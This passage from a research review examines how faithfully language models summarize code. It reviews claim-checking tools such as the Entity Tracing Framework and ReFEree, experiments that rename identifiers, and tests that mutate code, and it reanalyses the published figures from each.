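2. A language model lists the entities in the summary. Simple matching would not do, because words such as "list", "while" and "if" can be code or ordinary English. The software discards any listed entity that does not appear in the summary.
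3. The software looks for each entity from the summary in the list from the code. An entity with no match is a sign of an unsupported claim.
4. For each entity that does match, the software collects the sentences that mention it and asks a language model whether they describe it correctly.
5. If the model judges at least one description incorrect, the framework marks the summary as faulty.

The filter in the second step was necessary for weaker models. When the researchers had CodeLlama-7B list the entities in summaries, 36% of the entities it listed did not exist, compared with 0.15% for Llama3-70B. The final system used GPT-4o, whose lists overlapped with the human ones by 81%.

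The third step catches invented details that a reader might miss. One model's summary of a method containing the name `HubException` said that the method used a "Hub" API to retrieve transactions. The code has no entity called `Hub`, so the framework could flag that word. But most unmatched names are probably harmless. Between 9% and 20% of the entities in the models' summaries had no match in the code, which is several times the share of descriptions the annotators found incorrect.

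Maharaj and colleagues compared the framework with a direct approach, in which they gave the same model the code and the whole summary and asked it to list the entities the summary described wrongly.

| Model and approach | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, whole summary | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, entity by entity | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o, whole summary | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
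| GPT-4o, entity by entity | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

The large rise in F1, from 0.28 to 0.73, needs some interpretation. The direct approach's precision of 0.48 and recall of 0.50 have a harmonic mean of 0.49, not 0.28, so the figures can't be for faulty summaries alone. They appear to be averages over two classes, faulty and sound summaries. If so, a checker would get a recall of 0.50 by guessing, and the three figures for the direct approach would fit GPT-4o labelling about 95% of all summaries as faulty.

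The prompt may explain this. It required the model to output the wrongly described entities in a fixed format and gave no instructions for when there were none. A model given such a prompt will tend to report errors even when the summary has none. Maharaj and colleagues noticed that the direct approach often flagged entities that were not in the summary. The comparison therefore shows that this prompt failed badly, but not that GPT-4o would have done as badly with a neutral question about the whole summary.

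If the averages do cover both classes, the entity-by-entity version with GPT-4o caught roughly 70% of the faulty summaries, and about 60% of the summaries it flagged were faulty. Over 411 summaries, it would have caught about 91 of the 130 faulty ones and wrongly flagged about 62 others. That makes it useful as a first filter and clearly better than the document tests of Kang and colleagues, although the two studies used different material.

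The framework is less successful at locating errors, which was supposed to be its main advantage. On single descriptions, GPT-4o had an average precision of 0.59, recall of 0.69 and F1 of 0.61. Because only 3% of descriptions were incorrect, these averages are consistent with a checker that finds fewer than half of the false descriptions, and only about one in five of its flags is correct. These estimates are reconstructed from rounded figures, and the two sets of results agree only if the false flags were concentrated in a few summaries. Some of the false flags come from a rule that counts the model's "irrelevant" verdicts as "incorrect".

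Maharaj and colleagues call one of the two recurring failures they describe a "creative summary." When asked to summarize a method that writes a short integer into an array, Mistral-7B supplied a longer version of the method in Java. The names in the new code had no match in the original, so the framework treated them as unsupported, though the summary said nothing untrue.

The other failure lets false statements through. If a summary writes the class name `PreparedStatement` as the ordinary words "prepared statement", the software may not recognize it as an entity, and then it doesn't check the sentence. For example, CodeLlama-7B wrote that one method creates and executes a prepared statement, which is a database query with gaps for values. The visible code creates the query, fills the gaps and returns it without executing it. A reader would need to know whether the method runs the query,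 but the false claim could pass because the model wrote the class name in plain English. The software also doesn't check sentences that name nothing in the code, such as a claim that a method is safe to run twice.

GPT-4o also tended to accept false descriptions when the code called a function or library defined elsewhere. Like the model that wrote the summary, it inferred what the missing code did from its name.

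### When the evidence is in another file

Bae, Na and colleagues (2026), in *ReFEree*, aimed to solve this problem by giving the checker the missing definitions. They first identified the kinds of mistakes models make about code that depends on other code. Three models each summarized the same 100 Python and Java functions from popular projects, and three annotators read all 300 summaries. An error counted only if at least two annotators noted the same error in the same place.

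| Kind of error | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | CodeLlama 7B | GPT-4o mini | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong name | 14 | 23 | 15 | 14% |
| Wrong type | 24 | 24 | 10 | 15% |
| Wrong functionality | 51 | 55 | 28 | 35% |
| Irrelevant context | 39 | 52 | 36 | 33% |
| Other | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3% |
| Total | 132 | 159 | 93 | 100% |

An example of a wrong name is calling a function `should_exclude` when its name in the code is `should_remove`. An example of a wrong type is saying that a function returns a package's name as text when it returns the package itself. Wrong functionality covers misdescribed behavior. Irrelevant context covers claims about purpose or use that can't be confirmed from the code, as well as statements that are beside the point. For example, one summary correctly explained that UTC is the standard by which the world sets its clocks, so at least some of the errors in this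 category are not false statements.

GPT-4o mini made nearly one error per summary and CodeLlama about 1.6. These figures don't show what share of summaries had errors, because Bae and colleagues counted only the errors and a single summary can contain several. The rates are high partly because the prompt told the models to describe how the methods called by the function work, but gave them only the function. To follow the prompt, a model had to recall the missing code or make it up.

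The annotators' judgments also deserve some caution. The published example of wrong functionality is a summary saying that a Python function uses `inspect.getfullargspec` to retrieve the "full argument specification" of another function. The summary is correct, but the annotators marked it inaccurate on the grounds that `getfullargspec` first initializes a parameter and then returns the argument values. The function does neither. One wrong label doesn't discredit all 384, but if it is typical of the wrong functionality category, the count for that category, the largest, is too high.

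#### How the score works

ReFEree splits the summary into sentences and asks a language model four yes-or-no questions about each, one for every named kind of error in the table. If D is the set of sentences and f(S, C) is 1 when sentence S passes criterion C and 0 when it fails, then:

score = (1 / (4 × |D|)) × Σ f(S, C), summed over all sentences and all four criteria

The result is the share of checks that the summary passes. One published example is a summary of `convert_to_idn`, a function that rewrites the host name in a web address using only basic Latin characters. The summary has five sentences, each checked on four criteria, for a total of 20 checks. One sentence says that the function splits the address with `urlparse`, but the code uses `urlsplit`. Another says that it returns a list of the address's parts, but it returns the whole address as text. The last says that the function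 is particularly useful in web crawlers. ReFEree failed the first two of these sentences on all four criteria and the last one on relevance, so the summary passed 11 of 20 checks and scored 0.55. People had given it 3 out of 5.

The two results are close, but partly for the wrong reason. The sentence that uses the name `urlparse` for `urlsplit` makes a naming error, but it also lost a point for describing a type wrongly. Elsewhere in their paper, Bae and colleagues mark only five violations in this summary, which would have given it a score of 0.75.

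A proportion also hides isolated errors. If one sentence out of five fails one check, the score is 0.95, and in a summary of 20 sentences the same error gives 0.99. Bae and colleagues defend this by saying that people grade the same way, which may well be true. But if the false sentence says that a function keeps a file it deletes, a score of 0.99 is misleading. The Entity Tracing Framework's rule that one false description makes the summary faulty works better for a reader who relies on that sentence.

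#### Finding the missing definitions

To supply the missing context, ReFEree parses every file in the project and builds a graph. Each node is a named piece of code, and each link records a relation, such as one class inheriting from another or a variable receiving its value from a function. ReFEree follows links from the names in the function under review to the functions, classes and variables they refer to, then places what it finds above the code in the prompt. It includes the code for functions and variables, the developers' descriptions for classes, and stored documentation for outside libraries.

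The search stops after one step. If the function calls `prepare`, the checker gets the body of `prepare`, but not the functions that `prepare` calls. Bae and colleagues tried going one step further on the Python functions and got slightly worse results. They suggest that summaries rarely mention such distant code, so the extra text mainly distracts the model. However, a one-step search would miss a deletion two calls away. Class descriptions written by developers may also be out of date.

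#### Testing the checker on planted errors

The error study had produced too few examples of some kinds of error for a thorough test, so Bae and colleagues made a larger set. They showed ChatGPT examples of the four kinds of error and told it to write plausible-sounding summaries that each contained at least one false sentence. The resulting 2,055 summaries, 1,825 of Python functions and 230 of Java functions, contained 11,804 sentences. Three copies of ChatGPT, instructed to act as an editor, a reviewer and the code's original author, proposed labels, and three people accepted or changed them. In a comparison with labels that people had produced without suggestions, 89.5% matched and none differed by more than one point on the five-point scale.

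Because the errors are planted, their number doesn't show how often models make them unprompted. ChatGPT didn't always succeed in planting them, and the final labels rate 65 of the summaries as entirely consistent with the code. The test also somewhat favors ReFEree, because ChatGPT planted the same kinds of error that ReFEree asks about. ReFEree has this advantage over checkers that ask a more general question even though, as Bae and colleagues reply, the four kinds come from real summaries.

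The researchers compared the scores of ReFEree and 13 other methods with the human grades for whole summaries. Eight of the 13 compare a summary with a human-written text, and five compare it with the code. The table gives the average of three correlation coefficients for some of the methods, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. All the checkers based on a language model used GPT-4.1 mini.

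| Method | How it works | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Counts word runs shared with a human text | 0.017 | 0.068 |
| ROUGE-L | Finds the longest shared word sequence | 0.037 | 0.172 |
| SentenceBERT | Estimates similarity of meaning to a human text | 0.044 | 0.256 |
| SIDE | Estimates how well the summary fits the code | −0.054 | 0.025 |
| FActScore | Splits the summary into small facts and checks each | 0.391 | 0.355 |
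| G-Eval | Grades the whole summary from 1 to 5 | 0.400 | 0.406 |
| G-Eval with definitions | The same, with the missing definitions supplied | 0.418 | 0.463 |
| ReFEree without definitions | Four questions per sentence, function only | 0.404 | 0.438 |
| ReFEree | Four questions per sentence, with definitions | 0.459 | 0.480 |

Overlap metrics are close to useless for this purpose, which is consistent with Kang and colleagues' findings. SIDE does no better. It gave a score of 0.9999 to an inaccurate summary of a function that runs a shell command. According to the summary, the function runs the command through another function, `execute_command`, doesn't wait for it to finish, and returns a list of lines. The code contains no `execute_command`, waits for the command to finish, and returns a single piece of text.

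Bae and colleagues report that ReFEree improves on G-Eval, the best of the earlier methods, by about 15% in Python and 18% in Java. Much of that gain comes from supplying code definitions rather than from splitting up the summary. Without the definitions, ReFEree and G-Eval perform almost equally well in Python. When both have them, ReFEree leads by about 10% in Python and 4% in Java, so checking claim by claim still seems to help, but less than supplying the right code. FActScore, which splits summaries even more finely but checks each fact with only one general question, does slightly worse than G-Eval.

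None of the correlations is high, even though ReFEree's verdicts on single sentences matched the human labels about 93% of the time. The most likely explanation is that people don't grade a summary by counting its mistakes. Graders were told to consider whether an error would harm the reader's understanding, but the formula gives a wrong name the same weight as a wrong account of what the function does. Giving less weight to names and more to types and functionality raised the Python correlation only from 0.459 to 0.462. Four fixed weights may be too crude, because two functionality errors can have very different consequences.

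#### False alarms add up as well

Small error rates per claim add up to large ones per summary, and this applies to the checker's mistakes too. ReFEree raised a false alarm about functionality on 5.0% of the annotated sentences and missed a real problem on 1.6%. If the false alarms were independent, nearly a quarter of five-sentence summaries would get at least one from this criterion alone. The figure would be lower if false alarms cluster in the same summaries, but false alarms on the other three criteria would raise it.

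A test on comments written by developers supports the same conclusion. Human graders gave the 183 comments an average of 4.94 out of 5, so the comments were almost faultless. ReFEree gave them an average of 0.938, so they failed about 6% of its checks. That is a good result for grading, but if a tool alerted a programmer to every failed check, most of its alerts on documentation of this quality would be false. G-Eval scored the same comments much lower, at an average of 3.04 out of 5.

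The false alarms and misses are also more common in code with many dependencies. ReFEree was wrong about functionality in 2.6% of cases for functions without dependencies. For functions with 11 or more, it was wrong in 10.6%, even though it had access to the definitions. Programmers would most like to rely on a summary for this kind of code.

Checking a summary claim by claim takes only about ten seconds and costs about $0.004, compared with one second and $0.0002 for G-Eval. Using a stronger model may help more than using a more elaborate procedure. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 mini raised G-Eval's correlation on Python from 0.242 to 0.400, a larger gain than any from splitting the summary or adding definitions. The newest checker in either study, GPT-4.1 mini, dates from April 2025, so it is unclear whether today's models still judge better one sentence at a time.

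### Facts that no sentence mentions

Both systems start from the summary and so, like Kang and colleagues' tests, can check only what it contains. By ReFEree's formula, the description of `load_config` that says only what the name suggests should get 4 out of 4, the same as the one that mentions the overwriting and the deletion. The description with the invented check of required settings would rightly lose points, but only for that check.

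A claim checker would also pass the summaries in which Khatib and colleagues found only a general purpose and no mention of the changed logic. If used to choose between summaries, it would even favor vague ones, because each added sentence could fail the check, while omitted details are not penalized. Bae and colleagues deliberately excluded completeness, arguing that a false summary misleads developers however much it covers.

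To find omissions, a checker would have to work in the opposite direction, checking whether the summary mentions each thing the code does. The Entity Tracing Framework already provides part of what this requires, since its parser lists every entity in the code. A similar list for `load_config` would include `os.remove`, which the name-only description doesn't mention, but also `f`, `json.load` and `os.path.exists`, which most readers would want left out. The parser can't identify which of these matter to a reader.

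## What happens when names in the code are removed or misleading

Maharaj and colleagues' annotators could only guess that misleading names had caused some of the errors they found, such as the one about `getJobID`. Renaming experiments test the effect of names directly: researchers change a program's identifiers consistently, so that it still runs the same way, and give a model the same task on both versions. A faithful description of the program's behavior remains true after the change, so if the model's answers get worse, it was getting part of them from the names.

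Here is `load_config` with placeholders in place of its own names:

```python
def func0(para0):
    with open(para0) as var0:
        var1 = json.load(var0)
    with open(para0, "w") as var0:
        json.dump(DEFAULTS, var0)
    if os.path.exists(para0 + ".bak"):
        os.remove(para0 + ".bak")
    return var1
```

Library names such as `json.load` have to stay, and so does `DEFAULTS`, because the program defines it elsewhere. It is now harder to tell what the function is for, but just as easy to see that it overwrites one file and deletes another. If someone had renamed the function `back_up_config` instead, it would still run the same way, but a reader who trusted the name would expect it to create a backup, when it deletes one.

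The placeholders only remove information, whereas a misleading name like `back_up_config` supplies false information. A model that lacks information can still write a true description, though perhaps a vague one, but a model that follows a false name will write something false. Many renaming experiments measure only how far a score falls, which doesn't show whether the model lacked information or followed a false name.

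### Summaries of code without meaningful names

In *When Names Disappear*, Le and colleagues had four models summarize Python code before and after renaming. The code came from ClassEval, a benchmark of whole classes with descriptive names, and LiveCodeBench, which contains solutions to programming-contest problems. GPT-4o graded every summary, and the researchers converted the grades to a scale from 0 to 100. With the original names, the models scored 86–88 on whole classes, 56–66 on single methods, and 73–88 on contest solutions. The table shows how many points each model lost after renaming.

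| Model | ClassEval, whole classes | ClassEval, single methods | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.6 | 21.3 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 15.1 | 6.3 | 5.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 11.0 | 4.3 | 5.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 19.8 | 7.9 | 0.7 gained |

Scores fell by 11 to 29 points on whole classes, but by only about three on average on the contest solutions. Le and colleagues attribute the difference to how informative the original names were. The median variable name has about eight characters in ClassEval and about two in LiveCodeBench. Contest code also tends to follow standard algorithms, which a model can recognize from the structure. One contest function turns a string into a palindrome by comparing each letter with its mirror image and writing the alphabetically earlier of the two in both places. With or without the original names, the summaries correctly described it as converting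 a string into a palindrome by modifying characters symmetrically, but left out which letter the function keeps.

A class that implements the game Minesweeper illustrates the larger drops. With the original names, GPT-4o recognized the game and described how a player wins. After renaming, it described line by line how the code updates a grid and neighboring cells, and never mentioned a game. Le and colleagues call this a collapse, but a line-by-line account can be entirely true, and they don't report any false statements in this one.

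The marking scheme can't distinguish a false summary from a true one that misses the code's purpose, because both will get low marks. According to the paper, the judge considered five qualities, including faithfulness and how well the summary captured the code's intent, but the printed prompt is for a single mark out of five, based on how well the summary matches a reference description. The results also combine all the renamed code in a single figure, so they don't compare meaningless names with misleading ones.

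In *How Does Naming Affect LLMs on Code Analysis Tasks?* (2023), ChatGPT reviewed a C++ function named `gyjdfgadfsfvcvjhyt`. It reasonably replied that the names gave no indication of what the function was supposed to do and that some context would help. But the same reply misdescribed the code, criticizing its "single-letter variable names" and giving `kdsfjaldfie55qwer` as an example.

### Predicting what a program will output

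A summary partly describes a program's purpose, and names are evidence of that purpose. Le and colleagues therefore also tested output prediction, in which a model reads a program and an input and states the result. The code and the input fully determine the answer, so a model that traced the program correctly would give the same answer whatever the names were. A drop in accuracy after renaming is stronger evidence of a failure to trace the code than a drop in summary quality, which could come from losing clues about intent.

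For this test, the researchers kept only programs with many branches and loops, 37 from ClassEval and 96 from LiveCodeBench, and changed the names in each program in four ways. The table shows the percentage of correct first answers, averaged over the same four models.

| Names | Example | ClassEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | 85.1 | 90.4 |
| Placeholders | `method1`, `var2` | 81.4 | 83.5 |
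| Look-alikes | Long strings of nearly identical characters | 75.8 | 76.3 |
| Terms from another field | `adrenaline_fd` | 83.3 | 81.1 |
| Misleading | `compute_max` for a function that adds | 81.1 | 87.2 |

Every kind of renaming lowered the average score, but the effect varied widely between models. Llama 4 Maverick's score fell from 80.2% to 56.4% on LiveCodeBench with look-alike names, but rose slightly on ClassEval with placeholders. Each of the 37 ClassEval programs accounts for 2.7 points, so the smaller differences in that column could easily be noise.

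Scores fell most with the look-alike names, although these carry no more meaning than the placeholders. If lost meaning were the only problem, both kinds of name should have lowered scores by about the same amount. Some of the drop with look-alike names must therefore come from the difficulty of telling long strings of similar characters apart, which a person would also have. The drop with placeholders, about four points on ClassEval and seven on LiveCodeBench, is a cleaner estimate of the effect of missing meaning.

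Le and colleagues suspected that the models were also recalling some of the answers from memory. They had GPT-4o write new inputs that led to different outputs, then counted how often each model still gave the output for the old input. With the original names, GPT-4o did so on 13 LiveCodeBench samples and Llama 4 Maverick on nine. With look-alike names, each did so on five, and with misleading names, GPT-4o did so on two and Maverick on three. Familiar names apparently help a model recall a program and its published output, so some of the accuracy lost without those names had come from memory rather than from reading the code.

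*Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) describes a milder shortcut. A Java method named `binomialCoefficient` calculates how many ways there are to choose two things out of three. The model recognized the name and calculated the output from the well-known formula, without tracing the method. This works as long as the method does what its name suggests. If the method had a bug, the program's output would differ from the intended result that the formula gives. A model that describes code this way will describe a faulty method as if it were correct.

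Tests on more models also suggest that models rely on the function's name. In *CodeCrash*, Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025) had 17 models predict programs' outputs without first working through the steps. Replacing names with placeholders lowered accuracy by an average of 2.4 points on a set of programs whose functions were all originally named `f`. The average drop was 8.2 points on LiveCodeBench, where variable names are short but functions have names such as `makeSmallestPalindrome`, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 each lost more than 16 points. Memorization may again explain part of the difference, because people wrote the LiveCodeBench solutions for a public website, while a language model generated the programs named `f`. Step-by-step reasoning made the models more robust, and models built to reason at length were even more robust to most, but not all, of the alterations tested.

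### Misleading names compared with missing ones

Comparing false names with placeholders shows whether a false name does more harm than removing the real one. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) made this comparison on 20 short functions in Python and JavaScript. The functions came from an earlier experiment, reported in *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026), in which 50 computer science students tried to predict the outputs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

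| Reader | Original names | Meaningless names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8 | 64.2 | 51.8 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0 | 44.0 | 34.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.6 | 23.4 | 12.4 |
| Students | 40.5 | 38.7 | 38.0 |

The two strongest models did about as well with meaningless names as with the original ones, but their accuracy fell by 11 or 12 percentage points when the names were misleading. Four other models were wrong so often in every condition that their results show little about the effect of names. All six models are small, and the figures average many prompts over only 20 functions. The strongest model's loss was mostly in JavaScript, where accuracy fell from 58% to 38%, while in Python it fell from 70% to 65%.

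Nguyen and colleagues named every function `myFunct`, except in the misleading versions, which got false function names as well as false variable names. The original versions therefore had no descriptive function names to lose, which may be why the meaningless names did no harm. The comparison with the misleading versions is also complicated because their function names are descriptive as well as false.

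The students' accuracy hardly changed. Each condition had roughly 120 answers, so differences of two points could easily be due to chance. But the students took about a minute longer per question on altered code. They may have noticed that the names didn't help and read more carefully, or they may simply have been confused.

In the larger models that Le and colleagues tested, misleading names hurt performance no more than missing names did, and on LiveCodeBench they hurt it less. The two studies used different models, programs and false names, and neither study shows which difference was responsible. Output prediction is also an indirect test of whether a model relies on a name, because a wrong output seldom shows what caused the error.

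### Whether a wrong name pulls the answer toward its meaning

In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) designed a test that distinguishes models that follow misleading names from models that are merely confused. They took 600 functions from CodeSearchNet, a public collection of functions with their documentation, and replaced the names in each with those from another, randomly chosen function (the donor), leaving the rest of the code unchanged. If a function that sorts a list gets its names from one that sends an email, a model that describes it as having something to do with email has followed the names.

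In the clearest version of the test, the model received the renamed code and chose between two descriptions, the correct one and the donor's. The table gives the percentage of correct choices. Random guessing would average 50%.

| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Donor's names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.8 | 81.4 | 52.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6 | 98.6 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0 | 98.6 | 78.7 |
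| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0 | 99.0 | 76.1 |

Replacing names with placeholders made almost no difference for three of the four models, so they could pick the right description from the code alone. When the same code had the donor's names, those models chose the donor's false description in 21% to 27% of cases, even though the code was enough to reject it. This is better evidence that models rely too much on names than any drop in a summary score.

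The study appeared in September 2026 but tested older models, GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) and GPT-4o-mini (2024), and nobody seems to have repeated the test on current ones. This error is also easier to make when choosing between two sentences than when writing one, because the donor's description is one of the options.

The misleading names had less effect when the models wrote their own one-sentence summaries. Shen and colleagues found that these summaries were most similar to the correct description, less similar to the donor's, and least similar to a random one. The names may have partly misled the models. But the similarity scores count shared words, so a correct summary that mentioned a parameter by its new name would also score as closer to the donor's description.

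Names also affected how models checked descriptions. Shen and colleagues asked models whether a given description matched a piece of code. GPT-4o-mini accepted 77% of the correct descriptions when the code had its original names, 59% with placeholders and 39% with the donor's names. Someone who uses a model to check the summary of a badly named function should therefore expect it to reject correct summaries more often.

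Shen and colleagues warned the models that names might have changed, showed them examples, and in some cases asked them to replace every name with a neutral one before answering. Several summary scores improved, but no combination of these steps raised them to the level reached on the original code. Shen and colleagues also trained three small models on code without meaningful names. This made the models better at summarizing misleadingly named code but slightly worse at summarizing ordinary code, so it is not worth doing if most names are good.

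#### Function names, parameters and variables

Shen and colleagues tested which names matter most by replacing one randomly chosen identifier in each piece of code and scoring the resulting summaries against human descriptions, using ROUGE-L on a scale from 0 to 100. Summaries averaged 16.8 when the replaced identifier was the function's name, 18.5 when it was a parameter and 19.0 when it was a local variable. The function's name appeared only about 1.1 times in each piece of code, compared with 3.3 times for a parameter and 2.5 for a local variable, so the number of altered places doesn't explain the order.

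Shen and colleagues caution that this is only an association. Function names appear in different places from variable names, apply to more of the code and are usually more descriptive, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these differences. The measure may also contribute, because people often reuse words from a function's name when they describe it. A summary written without that name will therefore tend to share fewer words with the human description, even if it is just as accurate.

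The standard test does not rename outside functions. In a separate experiment, Shen and colleagues gave these functions new local names and moved the original names to a block of assignments at the top. Accuracy on matching code to descriptions fell by a further two to four points, compared with code that had placeholders and a similar block of irrelevant lines. The models apparently also use names such as `os.remove`. This use of names is harder to criticize, because the name of a well-documented library function reliably indicates what it does.

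### Wrong names beside correct comments

The one detailed experiment on a more recent model, reported in *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (Guzmán Lorenzo, 2026), had oddly mixed results. Guzmán Lorenzo asked Claude Opus 4.6 to turn deliberately unreadable JavaScript back into something a person can follow (deobfuscation). One of the programs arranges the points of a diagram by making them repel each other. Before scrambling the code, Guzmán Lorenzo renamed this force from `repulsion` to `attraction`, and the setting that slows the points down from `damping` to `amplification`. The scrambling tool then hid the names in an encoded table.

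In all eight ordinary runs, Claude decoded the table and put the wrong names in its reconstructed code. It did the same in all five runs on a second program, which finds the shortest path across a grid. Yet in 15 of the 17 runs scored for this, a comment in the same answer correctly described the operation. For example, a comment beside a variable named `attraction` might describe it as the strength of the repulsion.

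Instructions to check the names made no difference. Both wrong names appeared in all twelve runs, which used four different prompts, including one that warned that the names might be adversarial. Guzmán Lorenzo got better results by asking for an implementation written from scratch, where `attraction` appeared in one run out of five and `amplification` in none. Claude also corrected the wrong names whenever the code was readable to begin with, although each of those tests ran only once.

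Some of this has an innocent explanation. A person who deobfuscates a program usually wants to recover what its author wrote, and the author of this program wrote `attraction`. For that purpose, keeping the name is accurate, and the comment correctly describes the code. This explanation is less convincing for the runs in which the prompt explicitly asked Claude to verify that each name matched the mathematics. Someone who reads the names but skips the comments could also still be misled.

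The study is small. It covers 192 runs but only two programs, and all but nine runs used Opus 4.6. One person designed the programs, ran the tests and judged the comments, knowing which names were wrong. The same person runs a website whose code served as a further case study. The finding that comments were usually right rests on seventeen answers about one program, too few to be conclusive. It is worth replicating elsewhere, because it would mean that a newer model can keep a wrong name and still describe the behavior correctly.

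### Names as evidence of what code is for

Programmers choose names to tell other people what code is for, and the names are usually accurate. Shen and colleagues make this point, and note that people also use names to form a first idea of a program. Removing a name such as `MinesweeperGame` takes away evidence of the author's intent, so a model whose summary of the purpose then gets worse is behaving as a sensible reader would. These experiments therefore don't show that models should ignore names.

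This objection explains most of the drop in summary scores on ClassEval. Much of the judge's score depended on knowing the code's purpose, and renaming removed the best evidence of that purpose. A model that still described a Minesweeper game after the word had been removed everywhere might have recognized the rules from the code, but it might equally have been guessing.

Lower ROUGE-L scores are even weaker evidence about faithfulness, because a summary can score lower by being false, by being vaguer, or by being correct in different words. In the study by Shen and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo's summaries scored 18.75 with the original names, 14.97 with placeholders, and 12.76 with the donor's names. When the researchers put all the words and symbols of each function in random order, which destroys the program, the summaries still scored 15.04. A measure that gives nearly the same score for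 scrambled code and for working code with neutral names can't show whether a summary is true.

The objection also applies to one of the study's more striking examples. GPT-3.5-turbo had to complete a function that calculates how far numbers lie from their average, given only the beginning. It did so correctly when the names were neutral, but when the function was named `even_odd_count`, it wrote code that counted even and odd numbers. That conflicts with the opening line, which calculates an average. But the model had no description of the task, and a function's name is some of the best evidence of what the missing code should do. A programmer given the same unfinished function might well conclude that the opening line was the mistake.

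The objection doesn't invalidate the results from the choice between two descriptions. There the function was complete, its code fitted only one description, and the results with placeholders show that the models could tell which. A name can be good evidence of what the author wanted, but the code determines what the function does. The objection doesn't invalidate the drop on output prediction either, although remembered answers and hard-to-read names account for part of it. That drop shows only that models don't get their answers solely by tracing the code, not how often this leads to a false sentence in a summary.

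The models can read code without help from names. Shen and colleagues also asked three of them for the type of a variable, such as text or a list, in cases where nearby lines settled the answer. Replacing the variable's name with a placeholder or a misleading name changed accuracy by at most about three points, sometimes upward, and none of these changes was statistically significant. Names seem to matter less when the question is narrow and the evidence is close by. Summaries usually require a model to combine many lines, which gives it more chances to rely on a name where it hasn't worked out what the code does.

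Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence inside the models. In *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activity of five models with between 2 and 12 billion parameters. The probes had to detect what a variable was doing, such as adding up a total or keeping the largest value so far. Giving the variable a neutral name reduced their ROC-AUC by only 0.6 to 1.7 points, to about 0.88. So the models contain some information about a variable's behavior that doesn't depend on its name, though other names and comments in the code stayed the same. But when the researchers edited the code so that a variable no longer played its role, the probes still detected the old role about 70% of the time. The results also don't show that the models use this information when they describe code.

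The practical importance of these results depends on how often names mislead in real code, which the experiments don't estimate. The donor's names were usually absurd in their new code, whereas real misleading names tend to be nearly right. Neither placeholders nor a donor's names test how a model handles a name like `load_config` when it is accurate but incomplete. A nearly right name may be harder to notice than an absurd one because it fits most of the code. Familiar algorithms and text strings in the code can mislead in much the same way as names.

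Models that can act on what they read may depend less on names. *Capture the Flags* (2026) tested agents (models that work through a task in steps using software tools) on security puzzles. Renaming every identifier had little effect on how many puzzles they solved, and misleading comments did not fool them either. An agent that misreads a puzzle's code will usually fail to find the hidden text it is looking for and can then reread the code, but a model that writes a summary gets no such sign of a mistake.

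## Changing the code to see whether the summary changes

Unlike renaming experiments, which change only a program's names, mutation experiments change its behavior and keep the names. A model summarizes the program before and after a small edit. If the new summary would fit the old program just as well, it doesn't reflect the edit. Because the researcher knows what the edit changed, this design can find omissions that claim checkers don't detect.

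### Early tests on smaller models

Sontakke, Patwardhan and colleagues tried this method before ChatGPT's release, in the 2022 paper *Code Summarization*. They tested the code summarizers of the time, which were language models fine-tuned for that one task. Edits that changed a program's logic did not change the summaries. The models relied heavily on comments and on the names of functions and variables.

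Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study on Capability of Large Language Models in Understanding Code*, repeated the test with GPT-3.5 and three small open models. To avoid penalizing a model for unfamiliar code, they had each one solve the 164 programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark, in Java and in Python, and then summarize its own solutions. Four kinds of edit changed the code's behavior: negating a condition, deleting a condition but keeping the code it guarded, swapping an arithmetic operator, and deleting the line that gives a variable its value. Four others left it unchanged, such as turning a `for` loop into an equivalent `while` loop.

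For each program *i*, the researchers compared the summary before the edit, dᵢ, with the summary after it, dᵢ′. They measured the similarity with SentenceBERT and averaged over all *n* programs:

sensitivity = (1/n) × Σ [1 − sim(dᵢ, dᵢ′)]

A value of 0 means that the summaries did not change at all. The table applies the same formula to both groups of edits.

| Model | Java, harmless edits | Java, behavior changed | Python, harmless edits | Python, behavior changed |
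|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 7B | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| MagicCoder 6.7B | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

The summaries changed about as much after edits that preserved the program's behavior as after edits that changed it. Code Llama's Java summaries changed more after the edits that preserved behavior.

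The low sensitivity scores don't quite show that the models ignored the edits. Nguyen and colleagues wanted sensitivity to be close to 1 for edits that change behavior, but a good summary of a function with one altered line should repeat most of the earlier summary, so even a careful human writer would score far below 1. A similarity score such as word overlap may also barely change when a "not" is missing, so somebody has to read the summary to find out whether it reflects the edit.

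The study's examples do show clear failures. In one, Code Llama had written a correct Java function, `isPrime`, that checks whether a number is prime. The researchers negated both of its conditions, changing `if (n < 2)` to `if (!(n < 2))` and doing the same to the divisibility test. The edited function returns false for every number from 2 upward and true for every number below 2. Code Llama still wrote that the function checks whether a number is prime and returns false if the number is less than 2, when it actually returns true for those numbers.

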